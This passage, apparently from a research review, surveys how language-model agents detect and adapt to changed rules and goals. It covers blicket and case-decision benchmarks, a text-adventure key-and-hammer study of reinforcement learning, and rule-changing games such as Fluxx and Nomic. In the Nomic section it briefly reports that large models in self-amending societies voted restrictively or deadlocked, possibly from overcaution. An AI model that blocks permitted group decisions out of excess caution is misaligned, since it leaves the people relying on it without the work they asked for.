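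| Context graph and monitors | 41 of 43 (95%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 90% |

The overall score doesn't show the benefit of the graph. The basic version made eight errors after lighting the machine again, and in all eight it named all five objects as blickets. The agent had given up the old rule but hadn't tested which objects it could remove. The graph's structured testing helped with this, but it also brought more agents to the third activation, after which many wrongly submitted "A and B". The monitors greatly reduced that error.

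#### Were the old answers avoidable?

Alderete and colleagues attribute the old answers to the test's design, because the agent stopped before seeing any evidence of the new rule. But they identify these runs by the number of times the machine lit up. An agent that tested A and B again, saw the machine stay dark and still answered "A and B" would have the same count, but its answer would be a perseverative error.

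The effect of the monitors suggests that this may have happened, since the monitor for rule changes reacts only after it detects that a rule has stopped working. Alderete and colleagues also report that no agent gave the old answer after lighting the machine again. This is weaker evidence of flexibility than it seems, because each of those agents had already found a combination that worked under the new rule.

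Agents can also miss a change because they stop testing. In another version, the easier change came only after five activations, and only 3 of the 50 basic runs lit up the machine under the new rule. All 50 answers were correct, because the other 47 were submitted before the change. If the task had continued, those 47 agents would have kept using the old rule, with no plans to test it again.

### Factors that are replaced or reversed

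*AdaExploreBench*, Wang and colleagues' benchmark of case decisions, has far more possible rules than the machine, which has only a few. Each episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Each case consists of eight numbers, three of which matter, and each of those three pushes toward either a stronger or a weaker action. There are 56 possible sets of three numbers and eight ways to assign their directions, which gives 448 combinations. The agent must also work out how the three numbers combine, for example as a weighted sum or in order of priority.

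In one episode, the agent supervises production and chooses how strongly to intervene in an order, from leaving the schedule alone to moving the order to another line. At first, three factors warrant stronger intervention: more hours of labor remaining, a longer expected machine recovery, and a falling production rate. After the seventh batch, forecast machine downtime replaces recovery time as a factor, and a rising production rate warrants stronger intervention instead of a falling one. The effect of labor hours stays the same.

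Before each batch, the agent can run up to 16 test cases without lowering its score, and after each batch it sees its scores. The prompt warns that the rule may change and that a sharp drop in scores could be a sign that it has. The harness removes completed cases from the agent's history but keeps the scores and the test cases.

#### Stable and changing episodes

Wang and colleagues ran seven of their eight models on episodes with and without a rule change. A score of 0 corresponds to choosing at random and 100 to always choosing the best action.

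| Model | With a change | Without a change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 62.5 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9 | 67.6 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 37.7 | 50.6 | 12.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 41.1 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6 | 22.8 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12.3 | 12.4 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 8.7 | 0.6 |

The average difference is 5.3 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest score on episodes with a rule change, 67.3, but Wang and colleagues did not run it on stable episodes. The small differences for the weakest models don't mean that they adapted well, because those models learned so little of the original rule that changing it could lower their scores only slightly.

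Whole-episode averages also understate the effect of the rule change. The change comes after the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, so about half of the cases come before it. About half of the later cases have the same best action under both rules. Scores by batch show the effect more clearly. The six models that had learned something lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches, they were still between 6.9 and 19.2 points below their earlier level.

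GPT-6 Sol is one of those six, which makes its difference of 0.6 points puzzling. Perhaps the change prompted it to test more. It ran an average of 99 test cases in changing episodes and 57 in stable ones, so it may have stopped testing too early when nothing changed.

#### Evidence that the agent had but did not use

GPT-6 Sol's record in the production episode shows how an agent can update only part of a rule. Before the change, it correctly identified all three factors and their directions. Just after the change, it ran two test cases that differed only in the production rate. Raising the rate increased the score for authorizing overtime, a fairly strong action, from −0.08 to 0.12, which suggested that the direction of the rate's effect had reversed. The best action was the same in both cases, so an agent that looked only at the best action would have missed the reversal.

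In the next batch, GPT-6 Sol chose the strongest action for an order with a sharply falling production rate. This would have made sense under the old direction, but it scored −0.33. The best action would have scored 0.5. At the end of the episode, GPT-6 Sol correctly reported the replacement factor but still gave the old direction for the production rate.

Across all eight models, agents identified 33.5 percent of the changes that made up a replacement and only 10.8 percent of the reversals. The gap may partly come from the scoring, which credits a reversal only if the agent reports the correct direction both before and after the change. An agent that never found the factor therefore can't get credit for its reversal.

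The same problem affects another result, that agents gave identical reports before and after the change in 36.3 percent of episodes. Only 23.8 percent of the reports before the change named exactly the right three factors, so many of the agents that seemed to perseverate must have been holding on to a rule that was wrong from the start.

### Clear evidence, few alternatives and a reason to search

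Recovery was fastest when a single result clearly contradicted the old rule and there were few alternatives. In the reversal task of *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), accuracy fell to almost zero on the first trial after an unannounced change, then recovered after one error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did very well when one new object controlled the machine, but had more trouble finding the right three objects out of five. In the case decisions, which have hundreds of possible rules, no model fully recovered.

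The tool test doesn't fit this pattern. There were only three groups to try and failures were obvious, yet many agents kept using a group that had stopped working. The time-zone tool plausibly explains this, because an agent that can finish the job another way has little reason to search for the working group. DeepSeek improved a lot when the prompt told it to switch, which is consistent with this explanation.

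Detecting a change also isn't enough if the agent doesn't know what to do next. Alderete and colleagues tested a version of the machine that lit up only 70 percent of the time when the right objects were on it. The monitor for random behavior raised an alert in 77 percent of those runs. But accuracy was 73 percent with monitors and 77 percent without them, because the extra stage gave the agent no good method for weighing uncertain results.

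Harnesses can help by making an agent discard old conclusions. The agent in *EvoBelief* keeps explicit rules about its world and retires a rule when new results contradict it. When the key that opened a door changed without warning, the agent dropped its rule about the door, experimented again and returned to its earlier success rate. Keeping old evidence can do harm. When Wang and colleagues left completed cases in the agents' history, six of the seven models improved, but Qwen3.8 27B lost 3.9 points. It had almost stopped repeating its old test cases, so it had little chance of noticing that their results were out of date.

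Experiencing one change doesn't necessarily make an agent better at handling the next. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) compares 20 models in 18 environments, with changes occurring between tasks. In sequences with two changes, the average score over the first four affected tasks was 55.9 after the first change and 62.2 after the second. But the tasks and the changes were different, so the later tasks may have been easier.

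## A text puzzle in which the familiar tool stops working

In a text adventure, the player reads a short description of a place and types commands such as "open chest". *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) uses a small text adventure to study ambiguous failures. A key that normally opens a chest does nothing, and the player can't tell whether the key jammed or the lock has changed. The researchers set the odds of both, so they could calculate how many failures justify giving up on the key and measure whether training moves a model closer to that number or further from it.

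### Rules and goals that an experimenter can edit

Some text-adventure software stores a game's rules and goals as data. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) introduced a Microsoft program that generates text adventures. The program represents a game's state as a list of facts, such as "the apple is in the fridge", and each rule lists the facts that a command requires and the facts that it changes. In the rule files printed in TextWorld's *Knowledge Base*, a single line covers unlocking a container. The player must be in the same room as the container and hold the matching key, and the container must be locked. The command then replaces "locked" with "closed". An experimenter could edit this line so that unlocking a chest requires a hammer instead of a key.

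The win condition is also a list of facts, such as "the apple is in the player's inventory". In Microsoft's *Source code for textworld.generator.game*, each quest has a list of winning events, which the program can save to a file. An experimenter could replace "in the inventory" with "on the table" and leave every command as it was. This would change the goal without changing how the game works, whereas Baba Is You often changes both at once, as when WALL IS STOP becomes WALL IS WIN.

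Changing the goal during play would take extra work. TextWorld compiles each game into a separate program before play starts, so editing the stored quest has no effect on a game in progress. The experimenter would have to check from outside the game whether the agent has met the new winning conditions, or move the agent into a second game with the same state and a different goal.

As of December 2026, a search found no published text adventure that changes its goal during play. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) sets several goals in the same TextWorld world, but it uses a separate game for each one because a game has only one winning state. In *AgentOdyssey* (2026), side quests temporarily draw the agent away from the main quest, but the main quest still counts.

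### A new task at a single moment

The closest experiment, from Liu, Lin and colleagues' *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), changes the task at one point in a recorded game. It uses recordings from ALFWorld, a set of household text games, and two other environments. The researchers replaced the task description with a different one but kept the history and current observation, so the recorded move no longer suited the task. They then measured how often a model still chose that move.

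In most settings, the seven models chose the unsuitable move more often as the team fine-tuned them on recorded games. Qwen3-4B also chose it more often after reinforcement learning. In one example, Qwen3-8B was holding a phone next to a drawer, and the new task was to put two phones in a safe. The model restated the task correctly but then put the phone in the drawer.

Stronger models can also act on cues from the situation instead of the task. When Liu and colleagues replaced the task description with "xxxx" and let the model ask for clarification, GPT-5.6 Sol still acted in 81.3 percent of its ALFWorld responses. It acted in 99.7 percent of responses where the history suggested an obvious next step, such as putting down an object it had just carried across the room, and in 28.9 percent of those where the next step was open.

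These results show that a half-finished sequence of moves can influence a model's choice more than the stated goal does. They don't show what an agent would do if its goal changed in a live game, because the models never saw the old task, nobody told them that anything had changed, and each test ended after one decision.

Tests in other settings also change the goal partway through a task. *DynaRev* (2026) tests agents that use websites. A user might ask for a daytime flight from New York to Los Angeles, then add that it must be nonstop. The revision arrives when the agent reaches a set stage of the task, such as seeing the first search results, rather than after a fixed number of steps, because agents work at different speeds. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), an agent that was not a language model received a new goal a third of the way through an extended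 episode. It then scored almost the same as an agent that started afresh with that goal, even though its goal had never changed during an episode in training. In both tests, the agent receives the new goal directly, so it doesn't have to infer the change from failures.

### One chest and two tools

In the game built by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the player is in a room with one to three obstacles blocking the exit. Each obstacle has two tools next to it, such as a key and a hammer for a locked chest. The player can pick up a tool, use it on an obstacle, or leave once no obstacles remain. The game lists the valid actions at every step and gives a reward of 1 for leaving within the step limit.

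Each obstacle has a default tool, which is the key in the case of the chest. The chest can be in one of two hidden conditions:

- In the normal world, the key works 80 percent of the time and the hammer does nothing.
- In a changed world, the key never works and the hammer does.

Every failure produces the same message, "nothing". The hammer is the default tool for some other obstacle, so the player can't tell which tool is right just from how common it is.

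The environment changes how the model can leave the room, without notice. Leaving the room remains the win condition in both worlds and in every game, so the experiment can show whether a model learns to stop using an old tool, but not whether it would give up an old goal.

Each obstacle, including the lock, also stays either normal or changed for the whole game, and the player's expectation comes from earlier games. Using the key too often is therefore an error of habit, not a perseverative error.

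### How many failures justify a switch

Let ν be the probability that a chest has changed. Before trying the key, an ideal player believes with probability ν that the lock is a changed one. After k failures, Bayes' rule gives the updated belief, or posterior. In a changed world, k failures in a row are certain. In the normal world, each failure has a probability of 0.2, so k failures in a row have a probability of 0.2^k. The posterior is the share of the total probability that comes from the changed world:

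π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) · 0.2^k)

The same calculation is easier to follow as odds. Each failure is five times as likely in a changed world as in the normal one, so it multiplies the odds of a change by five. If 5 percent of chests have changed, the odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 5 to 19 after one failure, 25 to 19 after two and 125 to 19 after three. As probabilities, these are 5, 21, 57 and 87 percent.

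A belief of 57 percent doesn't by itself settle what to do, because the key might still work. Suppose the player holds both tools and has time for only one more attempt. The hammer wins if the lock has changed, which has probability π. The key wins if the lock is normal and the key doesn't jam, which has probability 0.8(1 − π). The hammer is the better choice when

π > 0.8(1 − π), or π > 0.8/1.8 ≈ 0.44.

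The table gives the chance of winning with each tool when 5 percent of chests have changed.

| Failures so far | Belief that the lock has changed | Chance that the key wins | Chance that the hammer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 76% | 5% |
| 1 | 21% | 63% | 21% |
| 2 | 57% | 35% | 57% |
| 3 | 87% | 11% | 87% |

It is therefore rational to try the key again after one failure, but not after two. If 30 percent of chests have changed, the player should switch after the first failure, because the probability that this chest has changed is then already 68 percent.

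In card sorting, the feedback is never wrong, so 0 replaces 0.2 in the formula and π(1) equals 1. A researcher who applied the card-sorting standard to the chest and counted every repeated use of the key as an error would penalize an ideal player.

The threshold also depends on time pressure. A player with time for two more attempts can try both the key and the hammer, and the order doesn't matter, so preferring the key doesn't reduce the chance of winning. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues therefore limited each problem to between four and seven steps during reinforcement learning. Picking up both tools, using the right one and leaving takes four steps, so the limit allows zero to three failures.

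### Models trained on nine million games

Nobody knows exactly how strongly an ordinary language model associates keys with opening chests. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on 9 million games they generated, written in a language of only 108 words and symbols. Most of the models had 10.7 million parameters.

A scripted player played the training games. It always tried the default tool first and, after k failures, switched with probability π(k). With a belief of 57 percent, for example, it switched 57 percent of the time, whereas a player maximizing its wins would always switch. The team calls the scripted player's behavior hedging.

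To compare a model with the ideal belief, they gave it games in which the key had already failed k times. They took the probability the model gave to using the alternative tool, p(A), and to using the default tool, p(D), and calculated the switch probability:

s(k) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(D))

A model's s(k) is close to π(k) if the model hedges like the scripted player, but it is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it if the model always makes the better choice.

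After this first stage of training, the models hedged almost exactly as the scripted player did. When 5 percent of chests had changed, they gave the hammer a probability of 22 percent after one failure and 56 percent after two, close to the ideal beliefs of 21 and 57 percent. They also switched more readily for obstacles that changed more often. For rules that appeared in only 900 of the games, the switch probability rose less steeply with each failure. Rare exposure made the models less responsive to evidence, although one might have expected a weaker habit to be easier to abandon.

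Players win less often when they hedge. With one attempt left after two failures, a player who always picks the hammer wins 57 percent of the time, while one who picks it 57 percent of the time wins about 47 percent. Reinforcement learning can close this gap by training a player to pick the hammer every time.

### Reinforcement learning makes the models decisive

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then trained the models with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same problem. They rewarded only the outcome, giving 1 for leaving the room in time and 0 otherwise. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then makes the moves in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

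Suppose a model makes four attempts at a changed chest. In three it keeps using the key and fails, and in one it switches to the hammer and wins. The average reward is 0.25, so the winning attempt gets +0.75 and the others get −0.25 each. The model becomes more likely to switch. If it had kept using the key in all four attempts, all would have scored 0, and it would have learned nothing from the group.

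One might expect this training to strengthen the habit, because the key usually works and most winning attempts use it. Instead, the models moved toward the better choice in both directions:

| Share of changed chests | Failures | Better choice | Switch probability before | Switch probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | key | 22% | 10% |
| 5% | 2 | hammer | 56% | 77% |
| 30% | 1 | hammer | 67% | 84% |

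The first row shows that these models switched less after one failure, whereas a model that had simply learned to abandon the key sooner would have switched more. On new problems, reinforcement learning closed 74 to 95 percent of the reward gap between the original models and the best possible player. The trained models' switch probabilities no longer matched the ideal beliefs, because the reward depended on winning, not on estimating the odds accurately.

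### Rare switches become rarer

In these training games, the scripted player often switched at the right time, so the models already tried the hammer often enough for reinforcement learning to reward it. To test a stronger habit, the team mixed in games by a second scripted player, who switched only after four failures, too late to win under the step limits used in reinforcement learning. By changing the mixture, they varied how often the right switch after two failures occurred, from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000. The share of changed chests stayed at 5 percent, so switching after two failures was still the better choice.

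At 1 in 23, 21 of 30 runs learned to switch. At 1 in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did, and reinforcement learning strengthened the habit, removing between a quarter and a half of the small probability that the model had originally given to the hammer. This happens because a group of attempts at a changed chest almost never contains a winning switch, so the model learns nothing from it, while groups at normal chests continue to reward the key.

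Most runs learned to switch tools for either every obstacle or none. The team tested nine obstacles, each with its own default tool. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none, 53 for all nine and 19 for some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points.

The models had evidently learned a general rule, such as "if the usual tool fails, try the other one". Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that all the obstacles share one mechanism inside the model, so success with any one of them strengthens the switch to the other tool for all of them. They haven't examined the models' internals to check this.

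### Counting successful groups

Whether the model learns to switch during a run depends mainly on how many groups contain at least one attempt in which it switches in time and wins. If each attempt succeeds this way with probability q, a group of N attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. The sum of these probabilities over all groups in the run is the expected number of groups with a success, which the team could calculate before reinforcement learning began.

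A run's chance of learning to switch was about one in ten with 10 expected successful groups, one in two with about 35, and about nine in ten with 80.

This count explains why large groups did worse when the total number of attempts stayed the same. A standard run had 102,400 attempts. Only 5 percent of the problems had a changed chest, and only half of those had a step limit long enough for two failures and a switch, so about one group in 40 could succeed. The fourth column below is an illustration in which each attempt in such a group has a 5 percent chance of a winning switch. The last column gives the actual results with the most common switch, 1 in 23.

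| Attempts per group | Groups in the run | Groups that could succeed | Expected successful groups | Runs that learned to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | 640 | 119 | 9 of 10 |
| 16 | 6,400 | 160 | 90 | 9 of 10 |
| 64 | 1,600 | 40 | 38 | 3 of 10 |
| 256 | 400 | 10 | 10 | 1 of 10 |

Under this assumption, every row has the same expected number of winning switches, 128. When the groups are large, many of these switches fall in the same group, where a second win adds little.

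The runs that had failed to learn a rare switch mostly needed more practice. When the switch appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, 15 of 20 runs learned it with four or eight times the usual number of attempts, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. The match is partly a result of fitting, because the team fitted the prediction curve to 400 runs that probably include these. For a switch ten times rarer, based on the count, a run would need about 40 times the usual number of attempts to have an even chance of learning it.

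Practicing the same problems again also helped. With groups of 256, showing the model the same 400 problems eight times raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 10 to all 10. Starting over did not help, because a fresh start discards the model's progress toward its first successes. When the team divided a fixed number of attempts among eight fresh starts, at least one of them succeeded in only 3 of 10 cases, compared with 9 of 10 for a single long run.

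To check that the result didn't depend on one training method, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues changed the method in twelve ways and repeated seven of the tests each time. In every setting, the number of successful groups predicted the outcome better than the number of problems or winning attempts. The number of groups needed varied; lower learning rates, for instance, raised it two- to threefold. Models with 1.3 million and 85 million parameters needed about as many groups as the standard ones, but the team's fitted formula failed to predict the results for a model size left out of the fit. The figure of 35 therefore applies to this game and training method, and should not be expected to hold for a large agent.

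### What happens in pre-trained models

These models are all tiny by current standards and learned only from games in an artificial language. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on OLMo-3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text. The prompt stated that even the right tool fails about 20 percent of the time. After a single failure, the final version of the model switched to another tool 74 percent of the time when the failed tool was among those it most strongly associated with the obstacle, and 95 percent of the time when the association was among the weakest.

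Habit therefore affected OLMo's decisions, but the model still switched very readily. If only 5 percent of the locks had changed, switching after one failure would have been premature. The team couldn't run reinforcement learning on this model because it won only 60 percent of normal games and lost most of the others by giving invalid commands. Nobody has tested the count of successful groups on a pre-trained model.

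Other experiments with pre-trained models show that an agent can fail to notice that an action has failed. ALFWorld replies "Nothing happens" to every failed command (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, *TALES*). In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) made 30 percent of otherwise valid actions fail with this reply. The right response is to try again, and a script that did so won all 134 of the benchmark's "unseen" test games. The best language model they tested, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on ALFWorld with reinforcement learning, repeated the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases.

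The agent usually carried on as if the action had worked and discovered the failure when its next action was impossible. It still won 87.3 percent of the unseen games, compared with 91.8 percent without the failures, but took about seven extra steps per game, so the success rate alone would miss most of the effect.

Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have caused this inattention. Chen and Chen also replaced the report of a successful action with "Nothing happens" and measured how much the model's next choice changed, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.01 before reinforcement learning and 0.03 after. A smaller model's score rose from 0.07 to 0.30 after training with GRPO. Valid actions always work in the standard version of ALFWorld, so training gives an agent no reason to learn to retry them.

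An outdated action may not produce a failure message. In *Experience Rot* (2026), Xu, Yin and colleagues (a different team from the one that built BabaBench) renamed a calendar tool's "attendees" field to "guests". Agents with earlier experience often used the old name, and the calendar accepted the request but saved the event without participants.

Rewarding exploration may make such habits easier to break. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared agents trained only to complete tasks with agents also rewarded for discovering objects, places and possible actions. In lost games, the agents trained only on tasks had a repeated-action rate of 63.4 percent and never recovered from an error, while the agents also trained to explore had a rate of 24.9 percent and recovered from 20.1 percent of errors.

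The two kinds of agent may have lost different games, so part of the difference may come from which games remained. But the improvement fits the results from the chest puzzle. A reward for exploring encourages an agent to try unfamiliar actions before any of them has won a game, which gives reinforcement learning more chances to find one that works.

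## Fluxx and Nomic, where other players change how to win

In most of the tests so far, either the agent changes the rules, as when it pushes word blocks in Baba Is You, or the experimenter builds the change into the task. In the card game Fluxx and in Nomic, a game of proposals and votes, other players change the rules to try to win. These changes can replace the win condition, and they are announced, since everyone can read the new rule. Each change is agent-made for the player who makes it and environment-made for everyone else.

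### A Goal that changes before the next turn

A basic Fluxx deck has 100 cards. One shows the starting rules, which are to draw one card and play one card per turn. The others are of four types:

- 19 Keepers, such as Music or Television, which players collect face up in front of them.
- 30 Goals, which state the Keepers a player needs to win. A new Goal normally replaces the old one, and it applies to all players.
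- 27 New Rules, which change things like the number of cards to draw or play.
- 23 Actions, which take effect once. One lets a player steal a Keeper.

There is no Goal at the start, so W(r) is empty until someone plays one.

Wright, Floyd and colleagues describe a two-player sample game in *The Game of Fluxx*. By the third round, Player 1 has one Keeper, Music, and plays a Goal that needs Music and Television. The table shows what happens to that position before Player 1's next turn.

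| Move | Goal in force | What Player 1 still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays Great Theme Song | Music and Television | Television |
| Player 2 plays 5 Keepers | any five Keepers | four more Keepers |
| Player 2 plays Television | any five Keepers | four more Keepers |
| Player 2 plays Hippyism | Peace and Love | Peace and Love |

Player 1 goes from being one Keeper short of winning to having no Keepers that count toward the Goal. Only the second of the two Goal changes was deliberate. Player 1 had just introduced a rule that the first card of each turn must be picked at random, and the card picked for Player 2 was the Goal 5 Keepers. Player 2 then chose to play another Goal, Hippyism.

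The next turn shows why perseverative errors are hard to identify in Fluxx. Player 1's random card is another Goal, which needs Love and Brain. Player 1 then plays the Keepers Peace and Milk. Peace was useful under Hippyism but not under the new Goal, so the move looks like a mistake based on the old rule. But Player 1 had to play three cards that turn and may have had nothing better to play. A later Goal might also need Peace. In card sorting, by contrast, a choice that follows the old rule gains only information.

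Player 2 wins that round by changing the Goal. Chocolate and The Sun are already on the table when Player 2 plays Squishy Chocolate, a Goal that requires exactly those two Keepers. A good player therefore has to look for Goals that fit the Keepers on the table, as well as Keepers that fit the current Goal.

### The proposal to use Fluxx as a benchmark

In 2019, Wright and colleagues proposed Fluxx, a game in which goals change routinely, as a benchmark for goal reasoning, the study of agents that choose and revise their own goals. They argued that researchers had tested such agents in too many different settings to compare them. They added that goal changes were usually rare in those settings, and that in computer games any new goal usually served a single fixed objective.

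Under the proposal, an agent has to notice when another player replaces the Goal and respond. It also has to plan which Keepers to collect and which Goals to play, and in what order to play them. Better agents would also predict the Goals that others are about to play. This may involve spotting deception, because a player can play a Goal without intending to pursue it. But Wright and colleagues don't require prediction, and an agent can play by looking only at the current Goal.

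Each version of Fluxx is described by the number of players and the maximum number of cards of any one type. The standard two-player game is 2-30-Fluxx, for example, because the largest group is the 30 Goals. An experimenter can make goal changes more or less frequent by changing the share of Goals in the deck. A simplified version has no Action cards and lets players see every hand and the whole deck. With no hidden information and much less disruption, an agent's reasons for a move are easier to see.

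Wright and colleagues built a simple agent that could play but reported no results for it. Their proposal also predates today's language-model agents, so it describes a test but gives no evidence of how such agents would perform.

A single prepared turn would be more informative than win rates alone, because the deal affects who wins. Suppose the agent has Love and Music on the table and Television and Peace in its hand, and the Goal is Great Theme Song. The agent can win on its next turn by playing Television. A scripted opponent then changes the Goal to Hippyism, so the agent must play Peace to win instead. If the agent may play only one card, its choice shows which Goal it is following. For comparison, the experimenter would run the same position without changing the Goal.

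### Nomic and its two kinds of rules

The philosopher Peter Suber invented Nomic in 1982 to model how a legal system can amend itself. In *Nomic*, the text that introduces the game, he describes it as one "in which changing the rules is a move". Players can amend even the rule that they must obey the rules.

Nomic starts with 29 rules. In the version printed in Suber's *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, a player proposes one rule change each turn, puts it to a vote, then rolls a die and adds the result to their score. A change needs a unanimous vote in the first two rounds and a simple majority after that, unless the players have amended this rule. The first player to reach 100 points wins. This would take a player about 29 turns on dice alone, at an average of 3.5 points per roll. Suber made scoring dull on purpose, so that the players would decide what kind of game they wanted.

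Thirteen of the rules are mutable, so an ordinary vote can change them. The other 16 are called immutable, but the players can vote unanimously to make one mutable and then amend or repeal it like any other mutable rule. If a mutable rule conflicts with an immutable one, the immutable rule prevails.

The win condition involves both kinds. Rule 208, which sets the target of 100 points, is mutable. But in an older version of the rules, reproduced in FOLDOC's *Initial Set of Rules of Nomic*, the immutable Rule 112 requires that winning always consist of reaching some number of points. Players who wanted the lowest score to win would normally need three proposals:

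1. Make Rule 112 mutable, by a unanimous vote.
2. Repeal Rule 112.
3. Amend Rule 208 so that the lowest score wins after, say, 20 turns.

If players skipped the second step, Rule 112 would still block the change, because when two mutable rules conflict, the lower-numbered one normally takes precedence. Each player proposes one rule change per turn, so everyone would know in advance that the win condition might change. In Fluxx, a single card can change it without warning.

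Changing the target from 100 points to 200 takes only one vote, but it is a poor test of whether an agent tracks the win condition, because the agent should still collect points. Making the lowest score win is a much better test, because an agent that kept voting for laws that gave it points would be following the old rule.

Nomic's initial rules include a second way to win. If a rule change makes further play impossible, or makes it impossible to settle whether a move is legal, the first player unable to complete a turn wins. Suber notes that a crafty player could get an innocent-looking rule adopted and win through the paradox it creates. An opponent watching only the scores would not see why the proposal mattered.

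### Why good players might vote everything down

A vote in Nomic affects the score as well as expressing an opinion about a proposal. Once a majority is enough to pass a proposal, anyone who votes against one that passes gets 10 points. A player whose proposal fails loses 10. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo are playing, and Ann votes for her own proposal. The table shows how the result depends on Ben's and Cleo's votes.

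| | Ben votes yes | Ben votes no |
|---|---|---|
| Cleo votes yes | passes, no bonus | passes, Ben gains 10 |
| Cleo votes no | passes, Cleo gains 10 | fails, Ann loses 10 |

Ben does better by voting no, whatever Cleo does, unless the new rule itself is worth something to him. His no vote either earns him 10 points, or takes 10 from a rival and denies Cleo her bonus. The same is true for Cleo. If both reason this way, every proposal fails and each player loses an average of 6.5 points per turn, counting the die roll, so nobody gets near 100.

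The group would then be stuck even though each player had read the scoring rules correctly. To break the deadlock, a player has to propose something worth more to another player than a no vote, or persuade the others to change the voting rules. Both require negotiation as well as an understanding of how to win.

### Groups of language models that make rules

*Scale-Dependent Collective Adaptation in Self-Amending LLM Societies*, a May 2026 paper by Peter Romero, had groups of language models play Nomic. It compared models of several sizes from two families and found that larger models did not always adapt better as a group. According to PulseAugur's summary of the study, *LLM societies show mid-scale optimum for collective adaptation*, mid-sized models were the most effective at adopting rules, proposed the most varied amendments and reached the most balanced consensus. Small models did little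 rule-making. Large ones tended to vote restrictively or end in gridlock, especially in groups that mixed models of different sizes.

This finding describes how groups make rules, and it does not rank the models by how well they follow the win condition. If the groups used Suber's scoring, the large models may have voted no because they understood the incentives better than the mid-sized ones did. They may also have been overcautious or unable to agree on wording. The small models' inactivity is also ambiguous. Suber's rules require a proposal every turn, so either Romero's version allowed players to pass or the small models failed to produce usable proposals. A model that failed to produce usable proposals could still know how many points it needed to win.

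Agents may adopt most proposed rules just because they are agreeable. Fortune (2026) reported on simulated societies in which agents voted on proposals. In the society run by Claude, agents cast 332 votes in favor of 58 proposals, an approval rate of 98 percent. Agents based on Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast agreed with one another about 55 to 85 percent of the time. If agents approve almost everything, the number of adopted rules depends mostly on how many they propose, and is not evidence that any of them could state the rules now in force.

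To test whether an agent tracks a new rule, an experimenter also has to make it play under that rule. In *NomicLaw* (2025), models deliberate over laws for short legal cases. The researchers used two language models to sort 2,200 proposals and justifications by legal theme, and people checked a tenth of the labels. This is useful for studying how models argue, but *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) points out that the laws never take effect, so a model can argue well for a law and vote for it without ever having to act on it.

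### Softmax's Nomic league

Softmax runs a league in which adopted rules do take effect. Softmax's *Nomic Fable* describes a game for three AI players, or "policies", which people submit to the league. The players take turns proposing rule changes, which they debate and decide by majority vote. A language model acting as judge then enacts the changes that pass and applies the whole rulebook each turn.

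A player wins by reaching 40 points, or by having the most points when the game ends. League games last 10 to 15 turns, but the players don't know the exact number. Players can also amend the 40-point target. If one player has 38 points, the other two have a reason to raise it, and their two votes are enough. An agent could anticipate this and offer one of them something in return for a vote. Agents have no such opportunity in card sorting, where the rule changes on a schedule and nobody benefits from the change.

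Most of the points initially come from luck. Each passed proposal earns the roll of a six-sided die, and every turn a random player gets the roll of a twelve-sided die as a windfall. Softmax itself calls the default game a lottery. In a 12-turn game, each player gets about 26 windfall points on average, with a standard deviation of about 13. Four successful proposals add only about 14 points on average, so a player who understands the rules perfectly can easily lose to a luckier one.

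Softmax ranks the policies over many rounds, which should average out much of the luck. But the rankings would still combine skill at drafting rules, persuading others and forming majorities with skill at following the current rules. They also list policies by what appear to be their entrants' usernames, not by language model, so they don't show which models play best. The records of individual games would be more useful, because one could check whether, after the players changed how to win, each player's next proposals and votes served the new win condition or the old one.

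The judge could still make the answer uncertain. Suppose the players agree that "the player with the fewest points at the end wins", but the judge still declares a winner at 40 points because nobody repealed that rule. An agent that stops collecting points follows the amendment as the players intended it, while one that continues follows the rule as the judge applies it. Suber foresaw a version of this problem for the 1982 paper-and-pencil game, warning that a bookkeeping program could end up making decisions that belong to the players. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) also stresses that such a program would be hard to write because it would need continual changes to keep up with the rules.

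Writing the laws as code would remove some of this ambiguity. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, agents managing a shared resource have to write their laws as executable code. Each law must pass a validity check and binds the whole group once ratified. If a Nomic win condition were written this way, an experimenter could compute the winning positions after every vote and compare them with what each agent tried to do next.

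## Whether agents miss the change or fail to act on it

Suppose the players in a game of Nomic vote to make the lowest score win, and one agent goes on collecting points. A count of its perseverative errors, like the counts used in card sorting, shows how often it follows the old rule but not why. There are at least four possible reasons:

- It hasn't noticed the change.
- It has noticed a change but hasn't worked out the new rule.
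- It knows the new rule but doesn't turn it into the right moves.
- It believes it is still supposed to pursue the old goal.

An agent may also have a good reason to wait, like a player who tries a key again because keys sometimes jam. One way to separate these explanations is to give the agent what it might be missing, such as a statement of the new rule, and see whether it recovers.

### Not noticing the change

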